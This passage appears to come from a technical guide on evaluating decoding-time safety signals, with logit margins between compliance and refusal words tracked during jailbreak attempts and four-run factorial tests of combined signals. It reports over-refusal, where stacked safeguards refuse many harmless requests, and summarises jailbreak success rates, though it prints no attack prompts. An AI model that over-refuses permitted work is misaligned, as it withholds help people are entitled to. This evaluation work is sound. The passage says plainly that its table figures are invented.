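Two settings can produce the same final answers while one of them is much closer to failing. Suppose the first token of a reply to a harmful request is "Sorry" with a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" with a probability of 0.48. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" every time, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. With random sampling, the model would start to comply 48% of the time in the first case and 1% of the time in the second.

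In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measure the balance between compliance and refusal throughout the answer. At every token, they take the average logit of the leading words on a compliance list, such as "Sure" and "Here's", and subtract the same average for a refusal list, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". A positive margin favours compliance. They test four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 720 harmful requests written as jailbreaks.

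In 40 per cent of the failed jailbreaks, but only 8 per cent of the successful ones, the margin favoured compliance before the answer began and refusal on average during it. A final label of "refused" therefore doesn't show whether the model favoured refusal from the start or shifted towards it later. Even when jailbreaks had almost the same success rate on two models, the margin could change differently. Methods such as SafeDecoding adjust only the first two tokens, so they can't help with a shift towards refusal that usually comes later.

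The average margin over the first five tokens predicted jailbreak success with an AUC of 0.77, only slightly better than the 0.75 for a simple check for refusal words. For one type of jailbreak on Qwen2.5, the margin's predictions were close to chance. The researchers also tried stopping any answer whose margin hadn't favoured refusal within five tokens. Successful jailbreaks fell from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent, and the rule never stopped an answer to a plainly worded harmless request. But it stopped the answers to 46 per cent of harmless requests written in the format of a jailbreak.

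For harmless questions, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. If a signal raises this total from 0.02 to 0.30, the model may still answer every question under greedy decoding, but the increase gives the operator an early warning of over-refusal.

These measures can mislead when the adjustment acts on the words they track. Adding 5 to the logit of "Sorry" lowers the margin on every prompt, whether or not the request is harmful. The useful figure is the difference between the change on harmful prompts and the change on harmless ones. The operator should also record the base model's logits at later tokens, which show whether it would keep refusing once the adjustment stops. As a further control, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) repeats its measurement with 16 unrelated word lists of the same size.

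Word lists also miss some refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes replies that offer help with creative writing and then decline to write fake reviews. Such replies accounted for only 4.3 per cent of its detector's misses, but any measure based only on a reply's opening will misclassify them.

### Testing two signals together

An operator who uses a safety signal and a factuality signal needs to run the same prompts four times: with neither signal, with each one alone, and with both. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) comes close to this design, since it tests an image contrast and a safety verdict together, then removes each in turn.

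The four runs show whether one signal changes the effect of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. It is

interaction = both − safety alone − factuality alone + neither

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each column is a percentage of 500 prompts.

| | Harmful requests answered | Factual questions right | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 20 | 60 | 5 |
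| Safety alone | 8 | 58 | 9 |
| Factuality alone | 26 | 68 | 6 |
| Both | 17 | 65 | 19 |
| Interaction | +3 | −1 | +9 |

The safety signal alone adds 4 points of over-refusal, and the factuality signal alone adds 1. If these effects were additive, the model would refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests with both signals on. It refuses 19 per cent, so the interaction between the signals adds 9 points. Testing each signal alone would have missed most of the added over-refusal.

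The interaction combines four measurements, so its margin of error is larger than that of any single measurement. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 points for harmless refusals and 3.4 for harmful answers. The 9-point interaction is therefore probably real, but the 3-point one could be chance. If all the runs use the same prompts, the operator can calculate the interaction for each prompt and average the results, which usually reduces the error.

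Combined safeguards can refuse harmless prompts that none of them refuses alone. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 60 per cent of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard when each ran alone, but all the safeguards together refused 83 per cent.

An interaction of zero doesn't prove that a combination is right. In the painkiller example, combining the two signals counted the same evidence twice, so the pair's probability of 0.80 for "Ask" was too high. Yet the interaction is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.20, or zero. The operator therefore also has to compare the pair with each signal alone. In the table above, the model with both signals answers fewer harmful requests than the unadjusted model, but more than twice as many as with the safety signal alone.

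An interaction can be positive for one model and negative for another. *SameFact* (2026) used a four-way design to study how the presentation of safety facts affects models' first actions. The interaction was 12 percentage points for a Qwen model and 28 for a Mistral model, but −24 for DeepSeek, based on the paper's figures. An operator who changes the base model should therefore repeat all four runs.

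Each further signal doubles the number of runs, so three signals need 8 and five need 32. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tests five changes to the design and training of small language models, runs a balanced half of the 32 combinations, twice each. Running only half makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. With two signals, the full comparison needs only 4 runs, so it can be repeated every time either strength changes.
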